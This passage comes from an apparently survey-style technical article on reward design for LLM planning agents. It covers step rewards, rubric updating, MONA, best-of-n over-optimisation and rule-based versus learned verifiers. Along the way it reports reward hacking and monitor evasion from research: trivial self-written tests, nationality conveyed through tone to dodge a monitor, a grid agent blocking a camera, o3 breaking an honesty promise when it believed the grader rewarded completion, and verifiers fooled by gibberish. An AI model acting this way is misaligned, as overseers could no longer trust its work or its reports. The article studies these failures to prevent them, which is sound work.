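On two of the three sets, the agent did slightly worse with step rewards based on GPT-4o than with no step rewards, so a stronger judge did not make up for a poor fit with the policy. Extra practice in answering questions doesn't explain the full version's advantage either, because a model trained on both tasks without step rewards scored 58.8, 58.6 and 27.6. However, the differences are only a few points.

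Using the current policy as its own judge works only if training maintains its ability to judge. In one case, a model trained only to search was asked what the East Sitting Hall in the White House was first used for. Its second search returned the right answer, a reception room, but the intermediate answer it wrote from that result was "2,161,000", a number copied from an example in the prompt. The search therefore received no reward, even though the model's final answer was correct.

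Retraining a judge on the planner's latest output requires labels from another source. OASES has known answers, and VAL can check plans for formal planning problems, but new itineraries or research plans may need new human ratings. If the labels come from the judge itself or a similar model, retraining may reinforce its errors. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots.

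Developers who grade with a rubric can update the criteria instead of the judge. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, do this for search agents in four stages:

1. For each question, a language model compares the most accurate run with the least accurate one and with the runner-up. It drafts criteria that describe differences in how the agent searched.
2. The software keeps a draft only if it gives the runs clearly different scores and those scores correlate with the accuracy of the answers.
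3. Once enough drafts have accumulated, the language model combines them into general criteria that apply to any question.
4. The software drops a general criterion if it repeatedly fails to separate the runs or no longer correlates with accuracy.

Only two criteria are active at a time. A language model compares pairs of runs on each criterion, and the result adds a small bonus or penalty to the answer's reward. One of the most used criteria is whether a run stops once it has enough evidence, which could counteract the credit that judges often give for needless tool calls.

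ARBOR raised accuracy by 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 points for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, compared with GRPO using answer accuracy as the only reward. The same language model wrote the criteria, applied them and measured this accuracy, but the trend was the same with a different judge. F1, which needs no judge, rose by 1.8, 2.4 and 1.0 points.

Combining the drafts in batches of eight worked best. Performance dropped with batches of 32, and Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to criteria that described an earlier version of the policy. Discarding each criterion after one question lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.7 points compared with the full method.

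ARBOR also gives the model something to learn from when all its answers to a question are equally right or wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of groups with identical rewards fell from 40.7% to 23.4%. This is useful but risky, because when every answer in a group is wrong, well-formatted runs can differ in reward only through the rubric. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even small bonuses have their full effect, and the judge's scores determine the whole update however little weight the developers gave them.

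The method also needs known answers to determine which criteria to keep. For research plans, developers would have to use expert ratings or experimental results instead. Selecting new criteria by their correlation with the old judge's scores would only preserve that judge's mistakes.

### Early steps that make later rewards easy

Suppose a travel agent first writes a checklist of the user's requirements, then an itinerary, and a judge grades the itinerary against the checklist. The agent can earn a high score by writing a short, easy checklist. The judge may approve both steps because every item on the checklist is correct and the itinerary satisfies them all. The models that Zhang, Mao and colleagues trained on a solver's verdict could be rewarded in a similar way when they wrote PDDL files that left out part of the goal.

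Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking: at least two steps are needed to earn the reward, and neither would be enough on its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages it by crediting each action with the rewards that follow:

r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

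r_I(sₜ, aₜ) + r_A(sₜ, aₜ)

The approval r_A reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see how each step helps. The agent would earn no extra reward for writing a short checklist that makes the itinerary easier to approve.

Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

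In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. A language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the task. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same correct output. Its code passed them but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, Gemini earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

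In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training conveyed nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raising doubts about an English applicant with identical figures. Its decisions were more accurate than is possible without knowing the nationality, and they got much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality. The model trained with MONA made decisions about as accurate as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

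The penalty for mentioning nationality doesn't seem to have caused the model's concealment, so this experiment is weaker evidence of monitor evasion than it may seem. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention it before this training.

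In the third setting, an agent on a grid is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. If it blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect two rewards. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, while an agent that optimised one step at a time with accurate approval did not. When the approval contained random errors, the agent had to look several steps ahead to solve the task reliably. Even with large errors, agents with some intermediate horizons performed well without cheating.

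MONA stops working if the approval depends on what happens after the step. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The policy learned to influence the copy through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Approval therefore can't come from counting successful continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* does. OASES also observes what each search achieves before rewarding it, which is the opposite of what MONA requires. OASES makes sense if the agent can't tamper with the measure of success, as with a fixed answer key, but MONA makes more sense if the agent can influence how its later work is judged.

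Under MONA, a model can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first but proved brilliant. They considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that returns the expected output for each test. If a planner writes its whole itinerary in one response, developers would first have to divide the work into steps small enough to judge.

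For planning, the hardest part may be finding a good overseer. The overseer has to judge whether a step helps to reach the goal, and the models that Huang and colleagues tested were much worse at this than at judging whether a step is legal. The grid experiment suggests that some error is tolerable, but the errors in it were random. An overseer that consistently favours busy-looking steps would train the planner to take them, even if the planner were optimised only one step ahead.

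### Learning to aim at the grader

A planner may write a good plan because it has learned to serve the user's request or because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, nobody can tell which from the plans alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart, though it studies reinforcement learning in general rather than planning rewards.

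The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they further train one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another, and a second copy on documents in which those preferences are reversed. Both copies then perform the same task, and the difference in their behaviour shows whose preferences influence the model more. The researchers train on documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise the test.

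They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
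| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader would reward honesty. The early version's results are harder to interpret because both sets of documents made it break the promise much less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty had an effect of its own.

Tests of coding style support the same conclusion. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on matters such as quotation marks, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little over training, so the later versions had become more responsive to graders in particular rather than to invented documents in general. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b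 to cheat on tests, a form of reward hacking, raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The usual remedies may fail against reward-seeking. If a judge favours needless tool calls, developers can correct the judge and continue training until the calls disappear. But a reward-seeking planner might only have updated its estimate of what the judge rewards. It would get the highest score from the corrected judge, so training would not change its underlying strategy. Its reward-seeking would show only when it worked with a flawed grader or none at all.

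Reading a model's reasoning helps detect reward-seeking but misses some cases. In targeted tests, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. The test with invented documents doesn't rely on stated reasoning, but it requires being able to train the model further. It also measures reward-seeking without removing it.

Training on a wider range of tasks may make the problem worse. A habit that suits one kind of task earns reward only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on any task. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to rely on this kind of reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, if the training is diverse enough. This prediction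 would apply to a planner trained on travel, tool use and research proposals together, although the mathematical model is not about planning rewards.

Training on invented documents could also help explain why Goel and colleagues' medical planner improved in other fields. Researchers could train one copy of the planner on documents in which graders value thoroughness and another on documents in which they value brevity. If both copies wrote equally thorough plans, the original training probably taught a general planning skill, but if the plans differed sharply, much of the improvement may have come from learning what graders like.

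## What goes wrong when a search maximises a learned score?

A search can over-optimise a learned score without changing any weights. Each plan's score combines its true quality with the scorer's error, so picking the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high. The more plans a search compares, the more the top score tends to overstate that plan's quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

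### The best of sixteen plans

Suppose that a plan's true quality and the scorer's error are independent standard normal variables, and the score is their sum. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 standard normal values averages about 1.77, so the best-scoring of 16 plans has an expected score of √2 × 1.77 ≈ 2.50. Because quality and error have the same variance, each makes up half of that score on average. The chosen plan's expected quality is therefore 1.25, which is above the average plan's 0 but below the 1.77 expected from selecting by true quality.

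Halving every score would correct the estimate, but the same plan would still win. If the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of quality, the highest-scoring of 16 plans has an expected score of 3.95 and an expected quality of 0.79, a fifth of its score.

Quality still rises with n here, because a higher score always means a better plan on average. With 1,000 plans, the expected score is about 4.58 and the expected quality 2.29, so the winner is better than before even though its score overstates its quality by more. The scorer in the first example would pick the better of two random plans 75% of the time, slightly more often than the best judges did on Plan-RewardBench's deliberately confusing pairs. An accuracy in that range doesn't by itself make a large n harmful.

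### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose quality is still standard normal, but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x above 1. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 plans, while a quality above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million. Almost every plan that scores above 10 is therefore an ordinary plan with a huge error.

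A search can accept only plans that score above a threshold and keep raising that threshold. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if error and quality are independent and the error has a much heavier tail, the expected quality of the accepted plans falls back to that of a random plan. It also proves that if the error's tail is light enough, as with normal errors, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality grows without bound. Best-of-n selection works similarly, since a larger n raises the score a plan needs to be selected.

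Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models for chat answers. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, though its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody seems to have run the same check on a model that scores plans. Kwa and colleagues warn that error and quality are probably not independent in practice.

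### When the highest scores are wrong

Independent errors can remove the gain from selection, but they don't make the chosen plan worse than a random one. That happens when the scorer gives its highest scores to bad plans. Suppose one itinerary in twenty is worthless because it relies on invented train times, but the scorer ranks these itineraries above all others. It ranks the rest correctly, and their quality equals their rank on a scale from 0 to 0.95. The expected quality of the best of n is then

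n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹

A random itinerary has an expected quality of 0.45. Choosing the highest-scored of four raises this to 0.62, the highest possible here. Choosing from 16 lowers it to 0.39, which is worse than picking at random, and choosing from 50 lowers it to 0.07. This happens even though the scorer orders 90% of random pairs correctly.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 60,000 answers to one prompt, reversing the scorer's ranking only among the top answers. Even when the reversal affected just 5% of answers, a softer selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples. They also trained small scorers on the preferences of a larger reward model, and true reward sometimes peaked and then fell. The data were general instructions and text summaries, not plans.

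They prove that as n grows, expected quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. Quality may therefore rise throughout, as it does with normal errors, or fall from the start. This result is weaker than the claim in their abstract that the rise and fall is inevitable.

The clearest evidence from planning comes from simulated robots, not language models. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) had the robots search for action sequences that a learned scorer rated highly. The search began with a policy that imitated demonstrations, and the simulator predicted the effects of actions exactly, so the scorer was the main source of error. Searching harder reduced true performance by up to 76%.

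In one task, the robot had to open a drawer. The scorer had learned from 300 comparisons by one of the researchers, whose choices matched the true ranking in 97.6% of the cases where they expressed a preference. Without any search, the imitating policy opened the drawer every time. With gentle search, the robot still succeeded in all 20 runs, but with harder search it failed in all 20. Accurate labels didn't prevent the failure because the search could find actions unlike those in the labelled examples. In a separate test, best-of-n selection did worse than a single noisy action from n = 16 onwards.

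### How a tree search loses the good plan

A tree search also uses scores for unfinished plans to decide which branches to keep, so an early scoring error can remove the only branch that leads to a good plan. If there is only one such branch and each of six rounds independently has a 90% chance of keeping it, the branch survives all six 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

Unlike the Tree of Thoughts agents, an influential early design called RAP can return to neglected branches. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, use one language model to propose actions and predict their effects. They describe four rewards for a step:

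- **Action likelihood** is the log probability that the model assigns to the action.
- **State confidence** is the share of several sampled predictions that agree on the most common result.
- **Self-evaluation** is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct.
- **Task heuristics** are measures designed for a particular problem, such as the number of goal conditions already met.

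Three of these measure the model's confidence, so they can reward confident mistakes. The task heuristic is more objective, but it relies on the state the model predicted.

RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search. At state s, the search chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q is the estimated future reward, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts visits to the branch below the action, and w sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for rarely visited branches, so the search can return to a branch whose score is mistakenly low.

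In Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues combined action likelihood with the number of goal conditions met. They found likelihood less reliable when the goal was still far away, which is when a search most needs guidance. Counting conditions can also penalise a necessary move. Suppose A is already on B, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The hand has to lift A off B before it can move B onto C, which lowers the count.

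RAP with LLaMA-33B solved 64% of problems that needed two, four or six actions, while the same model almost always failed when it only reasoned step by step. Newer models solve far larger problems without any search, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### How accurate the scorer has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how much a search depends on its scorer. The tasks were writing database queries and short programs for school mathematics problems. Like plans, programs have steps and a checkable result, but the results are indirect evidence about planning.

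They compared three methods. Re-ranking is best-of-n with five candidates. Iterative correction revises a complete program up to ten times. Their tree search extends the highest-scoring partial program, and gives each new step the best score among several completed versions.

The experiment controlled the scorer's accuracy by starting with scores based on the right answer and inverting some at random. At accuracies of 80% or less, tree search did worse than the other methods. Its performance rose sharply at 90%, where it began to overtake them. Iterative correction usually did no better than re-ranking until the scorer was perfect. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

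Results with real scorers fit this pattern. The table shows the percentage of correct queries on Spider, a set of database questions. A single query written without a scorer was correct 62.3% of the time.

| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 13B model | 69.7% | 61.5% | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| Same model, with execution results | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
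| Perfect scorer | 100% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

Every method did worse with the trained model alone than with no scorer. To improve the scorer, Chen and colleagues scored queries that would not run as zero and showed the model part of the output from those that did. The improved scorer helped all three methods, but re-ranking remained the best.

They also examined 28 Spider questions that, with the improved scorer, re-ranking answered correctly and tree search did not. In 17 of them, the scorer ranked a wrong query highest, and in the other 11 the search stopped before finding a correct one. Scoring a step by its best completion probably contributes to the first problem, because one overrated completion is enough to give the step a high score.

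The 90% threshold is a useful warning, but the figure may differ in other settings. The simulated errors were random, while a real scorer may repeat the same mistake along a whole branch. The programs also came from a 2023 model that produced only five candidates at a time, so a better generator or a different search could require more or less accuracy.

### When repeated sampling overtakes search

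If a reliable program can check finished plans, a simple alternative is to generate many complete plans independently and check them all. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this approach with beam search, which keeps the b highest-scoring partial solutions at every step. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one final solution is correct. They tested mathematics problems with two types of scorer, one that predicted whether a partial solution would reach the right answer and a PRM that judged whether steps were correct.

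PRM-guided search did better than the comparison method when each produced one solution, but worse when each produced 32. On the second-hardest level of the MATH benchmark, it was 13.5 percentage points ahead with one solution and 43.8 points behind with 32. On the easiest level, it was 8.5 points ahead with one and 11.6 points behind with 32. Search did worse with 32 solutions even though it generated eight candidate steps for every solution it kept.

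Yu and colleagues traced 77% to 89% of failures in searches guided by the first type of scorer to selection, meaning that a promising partial solution was available at some step but the scorer ranked it too low for the search to keep it. These failures were most common on problems with few promising candidates. Search is meant to help with such problems, but they also give the scorer the most opportunities to discard the right path.

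Coverage is the right measure for PDDL problems, because VAL can identify any valid plan among the finished ones. For a research proposal, the planner still has to choose among the finished plans, so higher coverage may not lead to a better choice. The experiments also used 7-billion-parameter models, and larger scorers might discard fewer good paths.

A newer test with language agents gave better results. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, had an agent propose four or eight actions at each turn of a computer-terminal task. A stronger model compared them and chose one to carry out.

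| Agent | No selection | Four candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

The agents also needed 40% to 50% fewer turns, partly because the stronger model avoided repeating failed commands. The small drop for K2-Horizon with eight candidates isn't good evidence of over-optimisation, since the benchmark has only 89 tasks and more runs reached the time limit.

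The method used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens as the agent alone. One of the selecting models, Kimi-K3, solves about 88% of these tasks by itself in public evaluations with different agent software, so a developer who can use Kimi-K3 would probably do better to give it the whole task.

### Limiting, softening and checking

Limiting n helps when true quality rises and then falls as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune estimates the best n from a sample of answers that have both the scorer's ratings and true ratings. In the example with invented train times, it would choose n = 4. The true ratings can come from a stronger judge, but the choice of n then depends on how accurate that judge is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that HedgeTune improves little on ordinary best-of-n, probably because best-of-n stays fairly close to the original model unless n is very large.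 Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a well-chosen n is optimal for winning pairwise comparisons under certain conditions, but that hacking remains possible. They propose a variant that provably removes hacking.

Softening the choice protects against small ranking errors and a few badly overrated plans. Soft best-of-n picks plan i, with score rᵢ, with probability

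exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ)

If three plans score 3, 2.8 and 1 and λ is 1, their chances of being chosen are 51%, 42% and 7%. A larger λ brings the choice closer to ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 gives every plan the same chance. Yu and colleagues tried the same idea within their search, and it raised the share of selection rounds that kept a promising path by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points.

Bakshi and Bose prove how much a softer choice limits the damage. If a planner chooses at random among the k highest-scoring of N plans, the gain in true quality can fall short of the gain in score by at most

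σ √(N/k − 1)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the N plans. For the single best of 256 plans, this is about 16σ, but for a random choice among the best 16 it is only 3.9σ. The softer choice also gives up some of the gain when the scorer is right. In the robot experiments, the safest rule they tested kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's performance on two tasks, so even there the robot would have done slightly better without searching. Adding labels for the planner's own action sequences to the scorer's training data helped most.

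Neither limiting n nor softening the choice can rescue a scorer that is wrong about most plans. Giving more weight to a checked final result can correct some of its errors. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, do this for agents that answer questions by retrieving documents, which is not planning in the sense of producing a plan of action. Their software builds a search tree and gives each step s the value

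V(s) = Q(s) + 0.3 × r(s)

Q(s) mainly measures how well the final answers reached through a step match the known answer. A trained judge sets r(s) to 1 if the step is sound and supported by the documents, and to 0 otherwise. If a flawed step has a Q of 0.8 and a sound one has a Q of 0.4, the flawed step scores higher overall, at 0.8 to 0.7. If the flawed step's Q is only 0.6, the sound step scores higher. The judge can therefore cause a step that reached the right answer by luck to be rejected, unless that step's Q is much higher than the alternative's.

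The judge has more influence than its weight of 0.3 suggests, because its ratings of later steps also add to Q. The search is used only to produce preference pairs for DPO training, and the trained agent answers without searching. Across five question sets, the agent's average share of exactly correct answers was 32.7% without the judge, 34.5% with a weight of 0.3, 31.4% with 0.5 and 33.4% with 1. These results are weak evidence for any particular weight, because accuracy doesn't rise or fall consistently as the weight increases.

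Kim and colleagues also tested scorers by having them choose among up to 128 trajectories per question. Two scorers trained for mathematics or general reasoning chose worse answers as the number of trajectories grew, often doing worse than a majority vote. The scorer trained for document retrieval remained stable. It did best when its scores were used only to weight the votes for each answer. This method is hard to apply to itineraries because two independently written trips are rarely the same.

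## When should a rule score the plan, and when a learned model?

If a task has a complete PDDL description, VAL can decide exactly which plans are valid, and a learned judge adds nothing to that decision. For most other tasks, a program can check only part of the plan. In studies that compare the two kinds of scorer, rules err mostly by rejecting good work and learned judges by accepting bad work, but this pattern depends on how the rules were written and which model was the judge.

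### Expert verdicts on web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of scorer with human experts. Six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents built on four language models and decided whether each run had achieved its goal. A second expert labelled some of the runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of those. The rules were the official checks of the five benchmarks that supplied the tasks.

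| Scorer | Precision: accepted runs that succeeded | Recall: successful runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |

The rules missed 44% of the successful runs, often over differences that didn't matter. One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the rule marked the run as a failure because it accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park". A strict rule counts any acceptable answer its writer didn't foresee as a failure.

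This undercounting makes agents look worse than they are. On the WebArena benchmark, the experts passed 55.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs, the rules 30.8% and the GPT-4o judge 64.1%. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts passed more of GPT-4o's runs (42.3% against 33.3%). Lù and colleagues use this as an argument against rules, but the GPT-4o judge also ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher, by 52.6% to 50.0%.

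The rules also accepted failed runs, which made up about one in six of the runs they accepted. Their precision ranged from 100% on one benchmark to 25% on another. Many of the judge's errors came from relying on the agent's account of what it had done. It passed one agent that had only put cereal in the basket when the task was to buy it, and another that claimed to have applied a filter when it hadn't. A program that checked the shop's records for the order would have caught the first mistake.

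The judges in this study are now old. *To Jev or Not to Jev* used 292 of the same runs, and its generative judges mostly erred by rejecting successful runs, as the rules did. Kev-4B, which returns a probability, had 88.0% recall but only 65.3% precision when it accepted every run rated above 0.5. Developers can raise that threshold, so learned judges don't have to be lenient. All the judges were good at detecting when an agent repeated itself but poor at detecting unintended side effects, which is a serious weakness if the agent makes bookings.

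### Rejected answers and an exploited verifier

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rules and learned models as rewards for training, using mathematics problems with known answers, not planning tasks. The rules were programs that compare a model's final answer with the known one. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average. Such a program may reject "180 minutes" when the expected answer is "3 hours". The programs missed a larger share of right answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to match.

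Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. With the rules alone, its average score on six benchmarks peaked at 55.0. When a small language model rechecked every answer the rules had rejected, the peak rose to 57.3, but training took 25.7% longer.

They also trained the small verifier on labelled examples, which raised its precision on a fixed test set from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But it did worse as a reward, and the policy's average score peaked at only 55.6. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers did not. The policy had learned to exploit the verifier, which accepted a single "{" or a long string of gibberish.

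A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training. The untrained verifier was also easy to fool with such tricks, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover them. A third verifier, xVerify, gives a verdict without writing any reasoning that an answer could influence. Its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. But xVerify needs a known answer for comparison, and itineraries usually have none.

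*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also trained models with both kinds of verifier and concluded that a strong model verifier matters more when answers are harder to check.

### A thousand plans

Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, of which 200 are good. A rule accepts 70% of the good plans and none of the bad ones. A judge accepts 90% of the good plans but also 15% of the bad ones.

| | Rule | Judge |
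|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 140 | 180 |
| Bad plans accepted | 0 | 120 |
| Share of accepted plans that are good | 100% | 60% |
| Good plans rejected | 60 | 20 |

These error rates are realistic. About 32% of the 292 runs in the later test succeeded. If that share held for all the runs Lù and colleagues collected, the GPT-4o judge accepted about 17% of the failed runs and the rules accepted about 5%.

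When filtering training data, accepting bad plans is a more serious error than rejecting good ones. A developer who uses the rule can make up for the rejected good plans by generating more, and would need about 1,290 plans to collect 180 good ones. The judge lets 120 bad plans into the training data, and the model learns to imitate them during supervised training. But if the 60 good plans the rule rejects have something in common, such as an unusual but valid route, generating more plans won't bring that kind of plan into the training data.

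In reinforcement learning, the judge's 120 bad plans do less harm than they seem to, as long as its errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with rewards of this kind and found that the direction of learning depends on

J = (share of good plans accepted) − (share of bad plans accepted)

If J is positive, training makes good plans more likely. If it is zero, the planner drifts, and if it is negative, the planner gets worse. The rule has a J of 0.70 and the judge has a J of 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, so training with either would improve the planner.

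The speed of learning also depends on σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, because the average gap between the advantages of good and bad plans is J/σ. When 20% of the plans are good, this gap is 0.70/0.35 ≈ 2.0 for the rule and 0.75/0.46 ≈ 1.6 for the judge. The rule therefore gives the stronger signal at first, but the judge's signal becomes stronger once about 46% of the plans are good. The formula assumes large groups. In groups of eight, the rule would initially reject every plan about 30% of the time, compared with 6% for the judge, and such groups give GRPO no signal.

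Suppose the judge's false approvals all occur because it accepts any plan that ends with "I have checked every constraint", as 15% of the bad plans happen to do. The planner can learn to add that sentence to every plan. The judge then accepts everything, J falls to zero, and the planner gets the maximum reward but learns nothing more.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors, mostly in mathematics and code, and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors, but another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar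 flaw that worked only half the time was not exploited.

False approvals also seem somewhat worse than false rejections, even when both are random. In experiments by Rad and colleagues, a code-writing model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J fixed at 0.3, it scored 14.6 when most errors were false approvals and 16.0 when most were false rejections.

Rules can also have exploitable flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose program checks only whether the predicted labels are right. Models trained on it learned to list the labels instead of working out the rule behind them, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Other flaws stay harmless for longer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on software tests that let some wrong programs through, and found that these programs did not become more common during training.

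### DeepSeek's choice and what came after

A well-known argument for rules comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained the model's reasoning with programs that checked answers, code and format. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks because, according to the paper, they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

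DeepSeek used neural reward models for general requests, where it had no reliable rules. It trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers to score helpfulness and another on 106,000 labelled prompts to score safety. But it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. The journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), lists as an open problem how to scale up reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward.

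Developers have since moved towards rubrics and judges that reason in text. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains agents that search for information and write long answers with citations. A language model scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every rubric item, and the paper argues that concrete items leave less room for the judge's biases. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that some research has shifted from judging answers to building, filtering and maintaining rubrics.

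*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For harder-to-check tasks, it drops the scalar reward models DeepSeek used earlier and has the model being trained judge answers using rubrics, while reinforcement learning also improves its judging. According to the paper, this makes scoring very robust and requires few human annotations. Because the same model plans and judges, the judge never becomes weaker than the planner, but it may miss the same errors the planner makes.

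These choices are compatible with DeepSeek's original objection, which concerned tasks that had good rules, because much of planning has no such rules. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* uses a language-model judge for computer tasks because writing a separate check of the computer's final state for every task would be infeasible. Having a model write the formal description doesn't solve the problem yet. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into PDDL had the right meaning. VAL would check plans against the wrong problem in the other cases.

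### The three designs compared

| | Rule-based | Learned | Data-derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | People write and maintain the rules; each check takes little computation | Every plan needs a model call; correcting the judge may mean retraining it | Software produces the labels or criteria, sometimes at great computational cost; usually a network still has to apply them |
| Coverage | Only conditions that someone wrote down and that the available data can settle | Anything the model can recognise from its input, including matters of taste | Whatever the records contain |
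| Granularity | Usually the whole plan; VAL also finds the first failing step | The whole plan or each step, but step scores are less reliable on progress than on legality | Often fine: a label per step from planners or continuations, or a verdict per criterion from papers |
| Transfer to new domains | Needs new rules; VAL needs only a new PDDL description | Often needs only a new prompt, but accuracy varies widely between tasks | Good in one unseen planning domain for a scorer with planner-made labels; little evidence beyond that |
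| Resistance to exploitation | High if the rules are complete; any gap stays open until someone closes it | Low, especially for judges that write out their reasoning | No better than that of the network that applies the labels or criteria |

A reward can transfer to a new domain even when the planner trained on it does not. VAL can check plans in any PDDL domain, but the model that Belcamino and colleagues trained with it solved no problems in two unfamiliar domains.

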